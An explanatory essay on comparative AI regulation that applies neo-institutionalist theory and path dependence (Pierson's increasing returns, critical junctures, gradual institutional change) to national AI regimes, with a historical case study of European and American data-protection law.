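# Why countries regulate AI differently: path dependence and neo-institutionalism in comparative technology policy

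## What differs between national AI regimes, and what institutional theory is

An AI regime is the body of laws, agencies, guidance and voluntary commitments by which a jurisdiction governs artificial intelligence. The jurisdiction is usually a country, but it can also be the European Union, which legislates for its member states. A handful of companies sell much the same models in Paris, Seoul and São Paulo, yet the governments there have written different rules for them. Neo-institutionalism is one family of theories that political scientists use to explain such variation. Its adherents trace political outcomes to the lasting rules, organisations, procedures and norms within which politicians work. On this view, governments regulate AI differently because they already had different laws and agencies, had to get bills through different procedures, and held different views of what a proper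 rule looks like. Other scholars put more weight on business interests, rivalry between states, or who won the last election.

Two events in 2026 show how widely AI regimes vary. On 2 August the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide AI models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord calls for over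 frontier models, meaning the most capable ones: internal monitoring of what a model can do, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as the formal adoption of industry self-regulation.

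### Four features of a regime

"Strict" and "lax" are poor words for this difference, because people disagree about what counts as strict. Four narrower features are easier to observe.

A rule is binding if a court or public authority can act against a company that breaks it. By that test the accord is not binding, however sincere its signatories were. That could change, since according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

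Regimes also differ in scope, which is separate from bindingness. A general AI statute covers AI across sectors, while other laws cover only particular uses, such as medical devices or recommendation algorithms. Confusing scope with bindingness leads to odd claims about which jurisdiction regulated AI first. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act is the first-ever legal framework on AI. That is defensible for a general statute, but China had already issued binding rules on particular AI services.

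Regimes also differ in their enforcer, which may be a new agency, an existing regulator with a new task, the courts, or the company itself. Three of the accord's four layers are inside the company.

A regime's start date is the feature that needs the most care, because a law's duties apply later than its adoption, often on several different dates. The EU has already moved some of these dates. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a European research project, describes the Digital Omnibus of 2026 as the first major revision of how the Act takes effect. The Omnibus delays some compliance requirements and reduces the burden on smaller organisations, but it also widens the restrictions on harmful uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Dating the EU regime by its adoption alone would miss these changes, which show that a regime can loosen some rules and tighten others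 in the same year.

All four features describe whole regimes, but the accord is only one instrument. Several American states have their own binding AI laws, so comparing the AI Act with the accord alone makes the EU and the United States look further apart than they are.

### Institutions and the schools that study them

Political scientists use "institution" to mean any lasting rule, organisation, procedure or norm that shapes what political actors can do and what they think proper, which is broader than the everyday sense of a body such as a parliament or a central bank. *Political Science and the Three New Institutionalisms* (Hall and Taylor, 1996) is still the standard overview of the field. Its examples of institutions range from constitutional rules to the standard operating procedures of a bureaucracy and the conventions between banks and the firms they lend to. Hall and Taylor distinguished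 historical, rational-choice and sociological schools, which all arose in reaction to the behavioural political science of the 1960s and 1970s. They found it paradoxical that scholars with such similar interests so rarely cited one another.

Historical institutionalists stress legacy and timing. They argue that the same forces can produce different results in different countries, because each country's existing laws and agencies shape the effect of a new technology. Early work in the school emphasised inherited policies and state capacity, meaning what a government's existing staff and offices are able to do. Later work added that a policy changes the society around it. Groups organise to fit the policy and acquire an interest in keeping it, which makes changing course difficult. This is the core of path dependence and the related concepts of increasing returns and critical junctures. Historical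 institutionalists also expect winners and losers, since existing arrangements give some groups better access to decisions than others. Hall and Taylor complain that some of the school's work shows that an institution was present and an outcome followed, but leaves the causal steps between them vague.

Rational-choice institutionalists began by asking why the US Congress passes laws that last, when in theory majorities ought to keep overturning them. Suppose three legislators must choose between an AI statute, official guidance and doing nothing. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers guidance, then doing nothing, then a statute. The third prefers doing nothing, then a statute, then guidance. By two votes to one, a statute beats guidance, guidance beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats a statute, so a majority would always prefer to replace whatever was chosen. These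 scholars proposed that procedure explains why laws last anyway. If the rules require a first vote between the statute and guidance, and a second between the winner and doing nothing, doing nothing wins. If the first vote is between guidance and doing nothing, the statute wins. If it is between the statute and doing nothing, guidance wins. Whoever sets the order of votes therefore determines the outcome, even though the legislators' preferences stay the same.

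Veto points are part of the same reasoning. A veto point is a stage, such as a second chamber, a court or a referendum, at which opponents can block a proposal. Ellen Immergut used the idea to explain why health-care reform went further in some West European countries than in others. Swiss doctors who disliked a bill could hope to defeat it in a referendum, whereas Swedish doctors had no comparable chance to block one and so had more reason to compromise. (The boundaries between the schools are loose. Hall and Taylor class Immergut's work as historical institutionalism but call this argument a classic piece of strategic calculation.) George Tsebelis generalised the point by counting veto players, the actors who must agree to a change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the harder it is to change the status quo.

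Rational-choice models are precise, but they usually take preferences as given, and Hall and Taylor warn that their predictions can change sharply with small changes in assumed pay-offs, which often have no data behind them. The school also explains stability better than change. If an institution lasts because nobody gains by departing from it alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, it is hard to see why anyone would agree to reform it.

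Sociological institutionalists doubt that officials start by calculating their interests. James March and Johan Olsen argued that officials often ask first what someone in their position ought to do in the situation, and only afterwards, if at all, what they stand to gain. On this view, governments adopt a form of organisation partly because others regard it as legitimate. Hall and Taylor's example is education ministries, which are strikingly similar across the world despite different local conditions. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called this tendency isomorphism and attributed it to pressure from more powerful organisations, imitation under uncertainty, and the shared norms of a profession. AI policy involves a lot of uncertainty, so imitation is a plausible source of similarity between national regimes.

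The sociological school has nearly the opposite weakness to the rational-choice school. Hall and Taylor found its accounts "curiously bloodless" because they describe practices spreading from place to place without anyone fighting over them. The school also counts symbols, mental scripts and moral templates as institutions, which makes culture itself an institution. With a definition this broad, researchers can attribute almost any outcome to an institution.

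Vivien Schmidt later proposed a fourth, discursive branch, which stresses ideas and the arguments politicians use to persuade one another and the public. Its scholars would examine whether a government came to talk about AI as a danger to citizens or as a source of growth, and who won that argument.

### One minister, three predictions

In a hypothetical case, a minister for digital affairs must decide whether to propose a general AI statute. Her country's data-protection authority has issued decisions for thirty years, and the opposition controls the second chamber of its legislature. Her officials meet their foreign counterparts every few months.

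A historical institutionalist would start with the country's data-protection authority. Its staff know how to investigate companies, and the companies have hired people who know its procedures. Both would rather extend a system they understand than learn a new one. The country will therefore probably pass an AI law that resembles its data-protection law and puts the same authority in charge, or pass no new law if the authority can stretch its existing powers. A neighbouring country with a strong telecoms ministry and no data-protection authority would probably regulate AI differently.

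A rational-choice scholar would explain the minister's decision by the votes she can expect. She expects the second chamber to reject her bill or remove its main provisions. Industry groups expect the same, so they have little reason to bargain with her. She will therefore issue guidance, which needs no vote. If her party wins control of the second chamber in an election, a statute should follow fairly soon.

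Sociological institutionalists would explain a minister's AI policy by looking at which countries her officials regard as peers and what those countries have done recently. If respectable states are now expected to have an AI law, they would expect her to propose one, probably with risk categories borrowed from abroad. She may do so even if hardly any companies in her country build AI systems and nobody has budgeted for inspectors.

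What happens after the election could help decide between these explanations. If her party wins the second chamber and still no statute appears, the veto-point explanation becomes doubtful. A statute that bypasses the old authority and sets up a new agency would count against the legacy explanation, and one that resembles no foreign law would count against imitation.

Real cases usually fit more than one school's explanation. Hall and Taylor discuss French workers in the 1950s who were deciding whether to accept an incomes policy, an agreement to restrain wages. The workers had a rational-choice reason to refuse, because their unions were divided and each could expect the others to cheat. Many of the unions also held syndicalist beliefs that discouraged cooperation, which is a sociological reason. Both explanations fit, and it is impossible to tell from the refusal alone how much each contributed.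 Hall and Taylor took this as grounds for combining the schools. For the same reason, finding that one school's explanation fits a country's AI law does not rule out the others.

### Lasting difference or convergence

Historical and rational-choice institutionalists mostly predict that differences between countries will last. Old agencies stay in place and constitutions rarely change, so countries that started with different institutions should continue to differ even when they face the same AI systems. Sociological institutionalists often predict convergence, because governments copy the forms that their peers and professional advisers admire. Yasemin Soysal, for example, argues that many states adopted similar policies towards immigrants because international ideas of human rights had made other policies look illegitimate.

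Sociological institutionalism can also explain why countries diverge. Frank Dobbin, a sociological institutionalist, attributed differences between French and American railway policy in the nineteenth century to the two countries' different conceptions of state and market. Countries can diverge because they have different ideas of what a state is for, or because they look to different peers. Convergence can also be shallow. Two countries may pass similar statutes while only one hires inspectors, which is a reason to record the enforcer separately from the text of the law.

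The broad claim that institutions explain AI policy can fit any outcome. Historical institutionalists can attribute lasting differences between regimes to legacy, while sociological institutionalists can attribute growing similarity to imitation. The claim is informative only if a scholar specifies beforehand which institution matters, through which steps it shapes policy, and what outcome would count against the claim.

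### The thesis in writing on AI

Writers on AI often state the thesis broadly. For example, Du (2025), citing the political scientists Levi and Steinmo, writes that neo-institutionalist scholarship attributes divergence in national policies to "fundamental differences in institutional structures, norms, and path dependencies". Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, compares the EU, the United States, China and the technical standards of the IEEE, an engineers' association. It applies the thesis to AI by contrasting the EU, with its traditions of human rights and individual privacy, with countries that put sovereignty, social stability and collective ethics first. These terms also appear outside comparative politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists path dependence and divergence between regimes among the social mechanisms likely to shape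 the future of AI, and treats the historical analogies for them mainly as heuristic.

Du coded policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and counted what they mention. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the references to regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. Where the documents dealt with global matters, cross-border data flows accounted for 32.6% of the references in the EU's documents, and international cooperation for 34.7% in the American ones. These counts help establish that the regimes differ, at least on paper, and the differences have to be described carefully before they can be explained. But the counts cannot by themselves separate one cause from another, so they do not test the thesis. The EU's attention to data flows, for example, could result from a long privacy tradition or from European firms lobbying for rules that burden American competitors.

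Du attributes Europe's privacy-centric AI law to a "privacy-centric" tradition, but this explanation is circular if the main evidence for the tradition is that Europeans keep passing such laws. A test needs an institution that an observer can identify without looking at the AI law, such as a data-protection authority with a founding date, a staff and a budget. It also needs a record of what that institution did while officials were drafting the law, and an otherwise similar country that lacked the institution.

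## How path dependence works and how to test for it

Political scientists use "path dependence" in a broad sense and a narrow one. The historian William Sewell used it broadly, for any sequence in which earlier events affect what can happen later. In an example from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, a group that has organised 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if it has fallen from 100% than if it has grown from 10%. But the broad sense does not imply that a path is hard to leave. Earlier events can even matter by provoking a reaction in the opposite direction.

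Margaret Levi defines path dependence more narrowly, as a term worth using only where a country has started in one direction and "the costs of reversal are very high". She prefers the image of a tree to a path. A climber can turn back or clamber across to another branch, but she usually stays on the one where she started.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) chose Levi's narrow sense of path dependence. He thought scholars had stretched the term to cover several processes with different origins and consequences, and that the broad version often meant only that history matters. He also favored the narrow sense because economists had worked out the conditions under which a choice reinforces itself, which tells scholars what causes to look for. The sociologist James Mahoney preferred to keep a broad concept and divide it into subtypes. Pierson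 conceded that nobody can finally settle such disputes over definitions, but he thought subtypes were risky when so many writers use the term without explaining it. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing AI regimes because every AI law is path-dependent in the broad sense, so that finding does not distinguish one country from another.

### The urn

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the red share rises by almost 17 percentage points, from 1/2 to 2/3. If the draws instead come out even until the urn holds 51 balls of each colour, one more red draw raises the red share by only about half a percentage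 point, to 52/103.

The red share eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. After two draws there is a 1/3 chance that both were red (1/2 × 2/3), a 1/3 chance that both were black, and a 1/3 chance of one each, so a red share of 3/4, 1/4 or 1/2 is equally likely. Likewise, after 100 draws there are 101 possible mixtures, all equally likely. A red draw makes the next red draw more likely, but the chance of drawing red always equals the red share, so on average a draw leaves the share unchanged. In this urn, early random draws have lasting effects, but neither colour tends to drive out the other.

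Lock-in on one option needs stronger feedback than the plain urn provides. Suppose the chance of drawing red is the square of the number of red balls, divided by the sum of the squares for both colours. With two red balls and one black, the chance of red is then 80%, compared with about 67% in the plain urn. With nine red and one black, it is almost 99% instead of 90%. One colour eventually fills almost the whole urn, and the early draws largely decide which. Pierson says in a note that models with only two possible end states are probably closer to many social processes than the plain urn is.

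Which urn better models a policy depends partly on whether the options can coexist. Drivers on the same road all need to follow the same rule, either keeping left or keeping right. But a government can combine binding rules for some uses of a technology with guidance for others, and may keep adjusting the mix for decades. Early choices would still affect later policy in such a country, as in the plain urn, but it would be misleading to say that the country was locked in to a single model of regulation.

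### From technologies to policies

The economist W. Brian Arthur, whose work Pierson relies on, listed four properties of increasing-returns processes. They are unpredictable, because several outcomes are possible at the start and partly random events determine which one occurs. They become inflexible, so a subsidy to a struggling technology is more effective early on. They are nonergodic, meaning the effects of early accidents do not cancel out over time. And they are potentially inefficient, because the option that prevails may be less beneficial in the long run than an alternative.

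Arthur also identified four causes of the feedback. High set-up costs reward staying with one option, people get better at what they do repeatedly, an option may become more useful as others adopt it, and those who expect an option to win adapt in advance, which helps it win. Douglass North, an economic historian, argued that all four causes apply to institutions. A new regulator, for example, needs offices, staff and legal authority before it can open its first case. Its inspectors learn from each investigation. Companies, law firms and insurers arrange their work around its requirements, and a company that expects the regulator to last has a reason to hire specialists who know its rules. North stressed that this happens across networks of institutions that fit together, so the feedback can be stronger for the network than for any single law. He also observed that people invest in the skills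 the rules reward, even if those skills, such as piracy, are not socially useful.

### Why Pierson expects more of this in politics

Pierson gives four reasons for thinking that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. One is that political action is mostly collective. A new party or lobby is expensive to start and worth joining only if others join too. Once it exists, members' expectations help to keep it going. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had once enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). Of the 58, 26 were still above the threshold when she wrote, and of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least five decades. Pierson calls this strong evidence of positive feedback. It is evidence of persistence, but the figures would be the same if Americans had simply gone on wanting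 what these associations offered.

Pierson's next reason is the density of institutions. An employee who dislikes a job can look for another, but a company that dislikes a national regulator must comply, lobby or leave the market. Law binds even people who disapprove of it, and they still adapt by training for it, building relationships around it and coming to identify themselves by the categories it uses. Pierson counts public policies as institutions here because they also set rewards and penalties for long periods, even if they are easier to change than a constitution.

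Political authority adds a kind of feedback that Arthur and North did not discuss. A group in power can rewrite the rules to strengthen its own position, and a small advantage can grow until the group's opponents give up. Open conflict may then disappear, so its absence is poor evidence of agreement. If nobody is campaigning to replace a regulator, everyone may be satisfied, or its critics may see no chance of winning.

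The remaining reason is that politics is hard to understand. A business can track its prices and profits, but there is no comparable measure of whether a law works, and its effects may take years to appear. People fit new evidence into their existing beliefs and tend to filter out what contradicts them. Officials who have always thought of a technology as a product-safety problem will therefore probably interpret the next accident as a product-safety failure.

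Pierson then argues that politics lacks the correctives that markets have. Rival regulators rarely compete to replace an inefficient one, and voters seldom learn enough to demand a better one. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 an adviser urged David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term deficit in Social Security, the American public pension scheme. Stockman replied that he had little interest in spending political capital on somebody else's problem in 2010. People who design institutions also make them hard to change, either to bind their successors or to make their own promises believable. Some European Union decisions require unanimity, for example, and amending the US Constitution takes several supermajorities.

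Pierson concedes in a note that governments, unlike any single participant in a market, can use coercion to order everyone to change at once. His example is Britain's adoption of metric units, but he considers it a modest one because the costs of changing were fairly low and the main difficulty was coordination. He doubts that governments can or will do the same when the costs are high.

### When a government switches

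In this argument, a government switches to a new regime if the gain it expects over keeping the old one, during the years it cares about, exceeds the burden of switching. Path dependence in Levi's sense means that this burden rises as the old regime ages. Feedback can also reduce the expected gain, because a regulator that improves with practice leaves less room for a replacement to do better.

The following table gives invented figures, in millions of euros, for a regulator in its second and twentieth years. The alternative would be worth 10 million more a year at both dates, and the government looks ten years ahead without discounting.

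| Invented figures, € million | Year 2 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over ten years (G) | 100 | 100 |
| New offices and staff | 20 | 40 |
| Retraining and lost expertise | 10 | 60 |
| New compliance systems in companies | 30 | 150 |
| Total cost of leaving (C) | 60 | 250 |
| G minus C | +40 | −150 |

In year 2 the government should switch. In year 20 it should keep the regulator, even though the alternative is just as attractive as before, because only a gain of more than 25 million a year would now justify the change. The obstacle is the new investment that the alternative would require. The table excludes money already spent on the old regulator. This is why Pierson warns against the phrase "sunk costs", which economists use for past spending that should not affect a decision.

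The result changes if the government looks only two years ahead, to the next election. G is then 20 million, which is less than C even in year 2, so the regulator survives before much feedback has built up. It would also survive if the alternative offered no gain. All these cases look alike from outside because the old regulator stays in place. A researcher needs separate evidence about G and C to tell them apart, for example from impact assessments, consultation responses or an attempted repeal.

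### Critical junctures and reactive sequences

Increasing returns explain why a choice lasts, but not how it came about. Historical institutionalists often trace the choice to a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define this as a relatively short period in which political actors' choices are much likelier than usual to affect the outcome. "Short" is relative to the process that follows, so a decade might be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but clearly not for one observed the next year. A juncture is also critical for a particular institution, so a crisis that remakes a country's party system may leave its regulators unchanged.

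By this definition, a critical juncture need not end in change. Politicians may come close to adopting a reform and then restore the old arrangement. Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to include these near misses, because comparing only successful reforms gives a biased picture of what makes reform succeed. They also ask for counterfactual analysis, a disciplined account of what could have happened instead. Options that decision-makers actually had, discussed and narrowly rejected are more useful for this than options that a historian finds attractive only in hindsight.

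Capoccia and Kelemen argue, against economists, that the choices that matter at a political juncture are usually those of powerful people. The economist Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. A few accidents of timing, such as a dog running into the road, put one side ahead, and the other drivers follow. In Europe, by contrast, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard across much of the continent. On Capoccia and Kelemen's view, a researcher should therefore study leaders, judges and officials before looking for lucky accidents.

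They also suggest a rough score for how critical a juncture was:

(P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ / T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the eventual outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 contributes about 0.33 through the first factor, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 contributes less than 0.05. The time factor is about 3.2 for a two-year juncture with an outcome fifty years later. If the outcome comes only two years later, the factor is ln 1, or zero, which makes the whole score zero. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to clear thinking and don't expect historians to calculate with it. This is sensible, since nobody knows these probabilities. The time factor is still instructive for recent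 laws. A statute that took three years to negotiate and has been in force for two would score below zero, however dramatic the negotiations were.

Mahoney, quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), sets the stricter condition that a path must begin with contingent events, meaning events that earlier historical conditions cannot explain. Few regulatory decisions would pass this test if it were taken literally, since officials' reasons nearly always have a history. A weaker requirement is that informed people at the time could have chosen differently. Some such requirement is necessary, because if earlier conditions made the choice inevitable, they explain the outcome and the supposed juncture adds nothing to the explanation.

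Mahoney also separates self-reinforcing sequences, in which an institution reproduces itself over a long period, from reactive sequences, in which each event responds to the one before and may push the other way. In the United States, for example, Prohibition took effect in 1920, smuggling and organised crime grew, public opinion turned against the ban on alcohol, and a further constitutional amendment ended it in 1933. Each step depended on the previous one, so the sequence is path-dependent in Sewell's sense. But it fits Levi's sense poorly, because Americans reversed course within fourteen years despite one of the highest legal barriers in any democracy. A scandal over a new technology could similarly lead to a strict law, complaints from industry and then a repeal.

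### Change without a break

Many institutions change a great deal without a short, dramatic period of upheaval. Streeck and Thelen (2005) proposed a typology of such gradual change in *Beyond Continuity*, and Thelen later developed it with Mahoney. Four of its modes are relevant here.

Layering adds new rules on top of old ones that stay in force, as when a government introduces subsidised private pensions beside an existing state pension. Drift changes a rule's effect while its text stays the same, as when a minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year that prices rise. Jacob Hacker's chapter in the same book applies the idea to the American welfare state. Conversion puts an existing institution to a new purpose. In the 1890s the German government strengthened the artisans' control of apprenticeships partly as a counterweight to organised labour, and unions later helped to run the system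 that grew out of it. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a summary of the typology, gives the market liberalisation of the 1980s as its example and adds that liberal arrangements had existed in a subordinate position before they became dominant.

These modes bear on path dependence in different ways. Reformers often resort to layering because they cannot repeal the old rule, so layering is consistent with a rule that is hard to reverse. But they may also layer because the old rule works and needs only a supplement. Conversion can avoid the set-up costs of a new agency, and Arthur lists such costs among the causes of increasing returns. Drift may result from a veto point that stops anyone from updating the rule, with no feedback involved. Early and easy displacement is the clearest evidence against lock-in. Because identifying the mode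 is weak evidence by itself, a researcher also has to find out why the reformers chose it over the others.

Gradual changes can also add up. Thelen has used the framework to explain shifts in economic coordination and social solidarity in the advanced political economies. Scholars who expected national models to remain stable had tended to treat each of these changes as a minor adjustment. Similarly, a country could keep its AI statute and regulator while a series of exemptions and delays changes most of what companies have to do.

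### Objections

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that inefficient lock-in is common or important. In Pierson's account of their argument, they distinguish path dependence that people could have remedied from path dependence that they could not. If everyone made the best choice they could with the information they had, the later discovery of a better option does not make that choice inefficient. Only remediable mistakes matter, and markets should make these rare. An investor who sees that a technology will be superior in the long run can profit by supporting it through its early losses, with the help of patents and capital markets. Critics also deny that the losing technology was better in many of the best-known cases, including the QWERTY keyboard.

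Pierson accepts that the argument has merit for companies choosing between products. He replies that some increasing returns benefit a whole region or industry, so no single investor can collect them, just as nobody can patent a good constitution. Politicians facing an election also have much less reason than investors to wait for distant gains. He adds that remediability is a standard for giving advice, while most social scientists want to explain why a society went one way. This last reply seems the most important for AI regimes. A country may be locked into a good law, so a researcher can look for lock-in without ranking AI laws. Pierson leaves the disputed technology cases to the economists, and those cases should not serve as proof that lock-in is common in politics.

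Herman Schwartz, a political scientist, questions whether the economic model applies to politics at all. In that model, small accidents put one option ahead, and its advantage grows as more people use it. Political institutions mostly begin with deliberate decisions by powerful people, and Schwartz argues that they last because such people keep defending them. Capoccia and Kelemen share part of this concern, as their discussion of traffic rules shows. Pierson answers that power can itself create feedback, since those who hold authority can use it to gain more.

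That answer is reasonable, but it widens the meaning of increasing returns. In Arthur's examples, an option becomes more rewarding for its users in general. An institution that survives through power may become more rewarding only for those who control it, while becoming more burdensome for everyone else. We can observe the difference when a government loses office. If the regime rests on staff expertise and companies' compliance systems, these outlast the election, and the new government should still find the regime hard to reverse. If it depended on a few ministers and their allies, the new government should find it fairly easy to dismantle.

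A more general criticism is that historical institutionalism can explain stability and change equally well. If a law survives, historical institutionalists can cite path dependence. If it falls suddenly, they can call that a critical juncture, and if it changes slowly, they can cite layering, drift or another type of gradual change. Pierson replies that path dependence limits change without ruling it out, because some options that were once realistic no longer are, while others remain open. He also argues that identifying the feedback that sustains an institution helps to predict when it will change, since change comes when new conditions disrupt that feedback. If a regulator lasts because companies have built their systems around its rules, a technology that makes those systems obsolete should weaken it. The same technology might have little effect on a regulator that lasts because its staff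 have rare expertise.

Capoccia argues that incumbents can delay, channel or prevent gradual change if the institution gives them control over the timing of reform, or if it has embedded cultural categories that favour them. Bernhard, in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*, examines junctures that lead to no lock-in. His main case is Germany, where several political regimes quickly replaced one another. He attributes this instability to external shocks, changing sets of political actors, and a mismatch between how an institution arose and what it needs to survive.

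These replies answer the charge only when a scholar names the feedback before knowing the result, since every law benefits somebody. Cases are also scarce. Pierson concedes that arguments about whole countries involve many variables and few observations, and he recommends studying intermediate stages of the process, where there is more to observe. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that comparison can help, because one country may have taken a course that a similar country rejected. But a government that legislates later may copy an earlier foreign law or deliberately avoid it, and the two cases are then no longer independent.

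### Four checks

Researchers can test path dependence in a particular country by asking whether alternatives were open, what kept the country on its path, whether reversing course proved difficult, and whether a rival explanation fits equally well. Each question has possible answers that would count against path dependence.

A researcher needs drafts, votes, consultation papers or rival proposals from the time to show that alternatives were open. A close vote or a draft that ministers nearly adopted would support the claim. The claim fails if older conditions, such as a constitution, left only one serious option. Those older institutions may still explain the result, but the decision on the new law was not a critical juncture.

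To explain what kept a country on its path, a researcher needs to identify a specific kind of feedback and show that it grew. Officials should be acquiring expertise that a different regime would not use, or companies should be investing in compliance and starting to defend rules they once opposed. The law's survival alone does not show such feedback. If neither the regulator nor the companies adapted to the law, or if their adaptations would be equally useful under another law, increasing returns are absent. Opposition that grows as people gain experience with the law would be worse for the theory, because it suggests a reactive sequence.

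The difficulty of reversal is central to Levi's definition, but it is the hardest part to observe because governments rarely attempt what they expect to fail. The best evidence comes from a serious attempt to repeal or replace a regime. Path dependence predicts that reformers will meet resistance from people who have adapted to the regime, have to pay for the transition, or settle for layering. A quick and easy repeal is evidence against path dependence. A regime that nobody wanted to change is weaker evidence against it, because G may have been small whatever the size of C.

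A law might last for reasons other than path dependence. The industry that wanted it may still be powerful, foreign competition may still favour it, or the same party may keep winning elections. Path dependence predicts that the law will outlast such conditions. If the law disappears as soon as its sponsors lose office, or if two countries with very different institutions adopt similar rules under the same commercial pressure, a rival explanation is better. Often both explanations will fit, and researchers then cannot tell from the case which is right.

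Most AI regimes are only a few years old, which limits what these checks can find. Researchers can already look for early feedback in hiring by regulators, companies' spending on compliance and the first lobbying to keep a rule. They can hardly demonstrate lock-in, because few governments have yet tried to reverse an established AI regime, and a young one should in any case be easy to leave. The checks may find more in the older institutions on which governments built their AI rules, some of which have had decades to accumulate staff, case law and defenders.

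## Two earlier technologies: data protection and genetically modified crops

Governments in Europe and North America had to decide how to regulate computerised personal records in the 1970s and genetically modified crops in the 1980s. The technologies were much the same on both sides of the Atlantic but the rules differed, and enough time has passed to see which early choices lasted. Path dependence explains data protection fairly well. It explains genetically modified crops less well, because by some accounts Americans and Europeans swapped places as the stricter regulators, and because the EU loosened part of its crop law in 2026.

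### Similar principles, different enforcement

By the late 1960s governments and large companies were moving their files on individuals to computers. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US health department proposed a code of fair information practices. It would ban secret databanks, let people see and correct their records, and require organisations to get consent before using data for a new purpose. Sweden passed the first national data-protection law the same year. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, issued guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, followed with a convention in 1981. The drafters of the two texts consulted each other closely and reached much the same principles.

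In *Regulating Privacy*, Bennett (1992) compared the data protection laws that the United States, Britain, West Germany and Sweden made between the late 1960s and the 1980s. Bennett found that the laws had very similar principles but that the four countries enforced them with different instruments. The United States relied on citizens to go to court. Britain kept a register of organisations that held personal data, West Germany appointed a commissioner to hear complaints and advise officials, and Sweden required a licence. An American therefore had to find any error in their government file and sue if the agency would not correct it. In Sweden, the data inspectorate could refuse permission for a file or impose conditions before anyone set it up.

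Shared professional norms, one source of isomorphism, could explain why countries adopted common principles, while each country's existing courts and agencies could explain its choice of instruments.

The US Privacy Act of 1974 was also narrower than the European laws. It bound federal agencies but did not cover most company records. Congress regulated companies one industry at a time. It had already legislated on credit reports in 1970, and it protected video-rental records in 1988 after a newspaper published a list of films that a Supreme Court nominee had rented. Newman, in *Protectors of Privacy*, calls this a limited regime. In a comprehensive regime, the European type, an independent authority enforces one set of rules for government and business.

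### How national authorities obtained a European law

Newman traces the EU's privacy law to the national authorities that some European countries set up in the 1970s. Legislators gave these authorities staff and legal powers, which in some countries included the power to block exports of personal data. The staff became experts, and from 1979 the heads of the authorities met at annual conferences. A company could avoid a strict law by moving its files to a neighbouring country that had no privacy law, a problem that the authorities shared and that none of them could solve alone.

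In 1989 France's data-protection authority stopped Fiat from sending personnel records to Italy, which had no data-protection law, until the company's Italian headquarters agreed by contract to follow French standards. More decisions like this would have obstructed the single market, which the European Community wanted to complete by the end of 1992. The Commission had only recommended the Council of Europe's convention until then, but in 1990 it proposed a directive, an EU law that member states carry out through their own legislation. According to Newman, the authorities' threat to block data flows helped persuade the Commission.

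The 1995 Directive required every member state to have an independent data protection authority and brought these authorities together in an official advisory group. A few regulators had used their powers to obtain a law that created more regulators, who then had their own reasons to defend and extend it. This is the kind of feedback that Pierson's theory requires, and each step in the sequence can be dated.

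Powerful European firms and several governments had opposed the law, which is a problem for two standard theories of European integration. Liberal intergovernmentalists expect EU laws to reflect bargains between governments that represent their countries' main economic interests. Neofunctionalists expect cross-border interest groups and officials in Brussels to lead, but here business was largely hostile and the Commission was slow to act. The national authorities had expertise, legal powers and contacts with one another, and they had wanted a European law before the Commission did.

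The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and applied from 2018, replaced the Directive. Lofgren and Webster (2009) found in *Policy Innovation, Convergence and Divergence* that three member states, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom, had carried out the Directive in quite different ways. A regulation applies directly in every member state, which leaves less room for such variation. The EU kept the principles and the authorities and added much larger fines.

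The authorities' influence does not fully explain how strict the GDPR became. Business groups dominated the consultations before the Commission's draft, yet the draft was closer to what civil-society groups wanted. Members of the European Parliament were then very receptive to business lobbying until 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made privacy a prominent public issue. Without the disclosures, the EU would probably still have passed a new law, enforced by the same authorities, but perhaps a weaker one.

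### The four checks on data protection

Legislators in the 1970s had alternatives. In the United States, Senator Sam Ervin's original 1974 bill covered companies as well as government, and the Senate voted for a permanent privacy commission. In the compromise with the House of Representatives, Congress settled for a temporary commission to study the subject. European governments also had a choice, as the differences between British registration, Swedish licensing and the German commissioner indicate.

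The evidence of feedback is unusually good because the authorities existed and held their powers before the European laws they influenced. How much they achieved depended on their country's political system. German regulators had more influence on policy than their British counterpart, partly because Germany's federal structure gave them more places to make their case. Differences between political parties mattered little.

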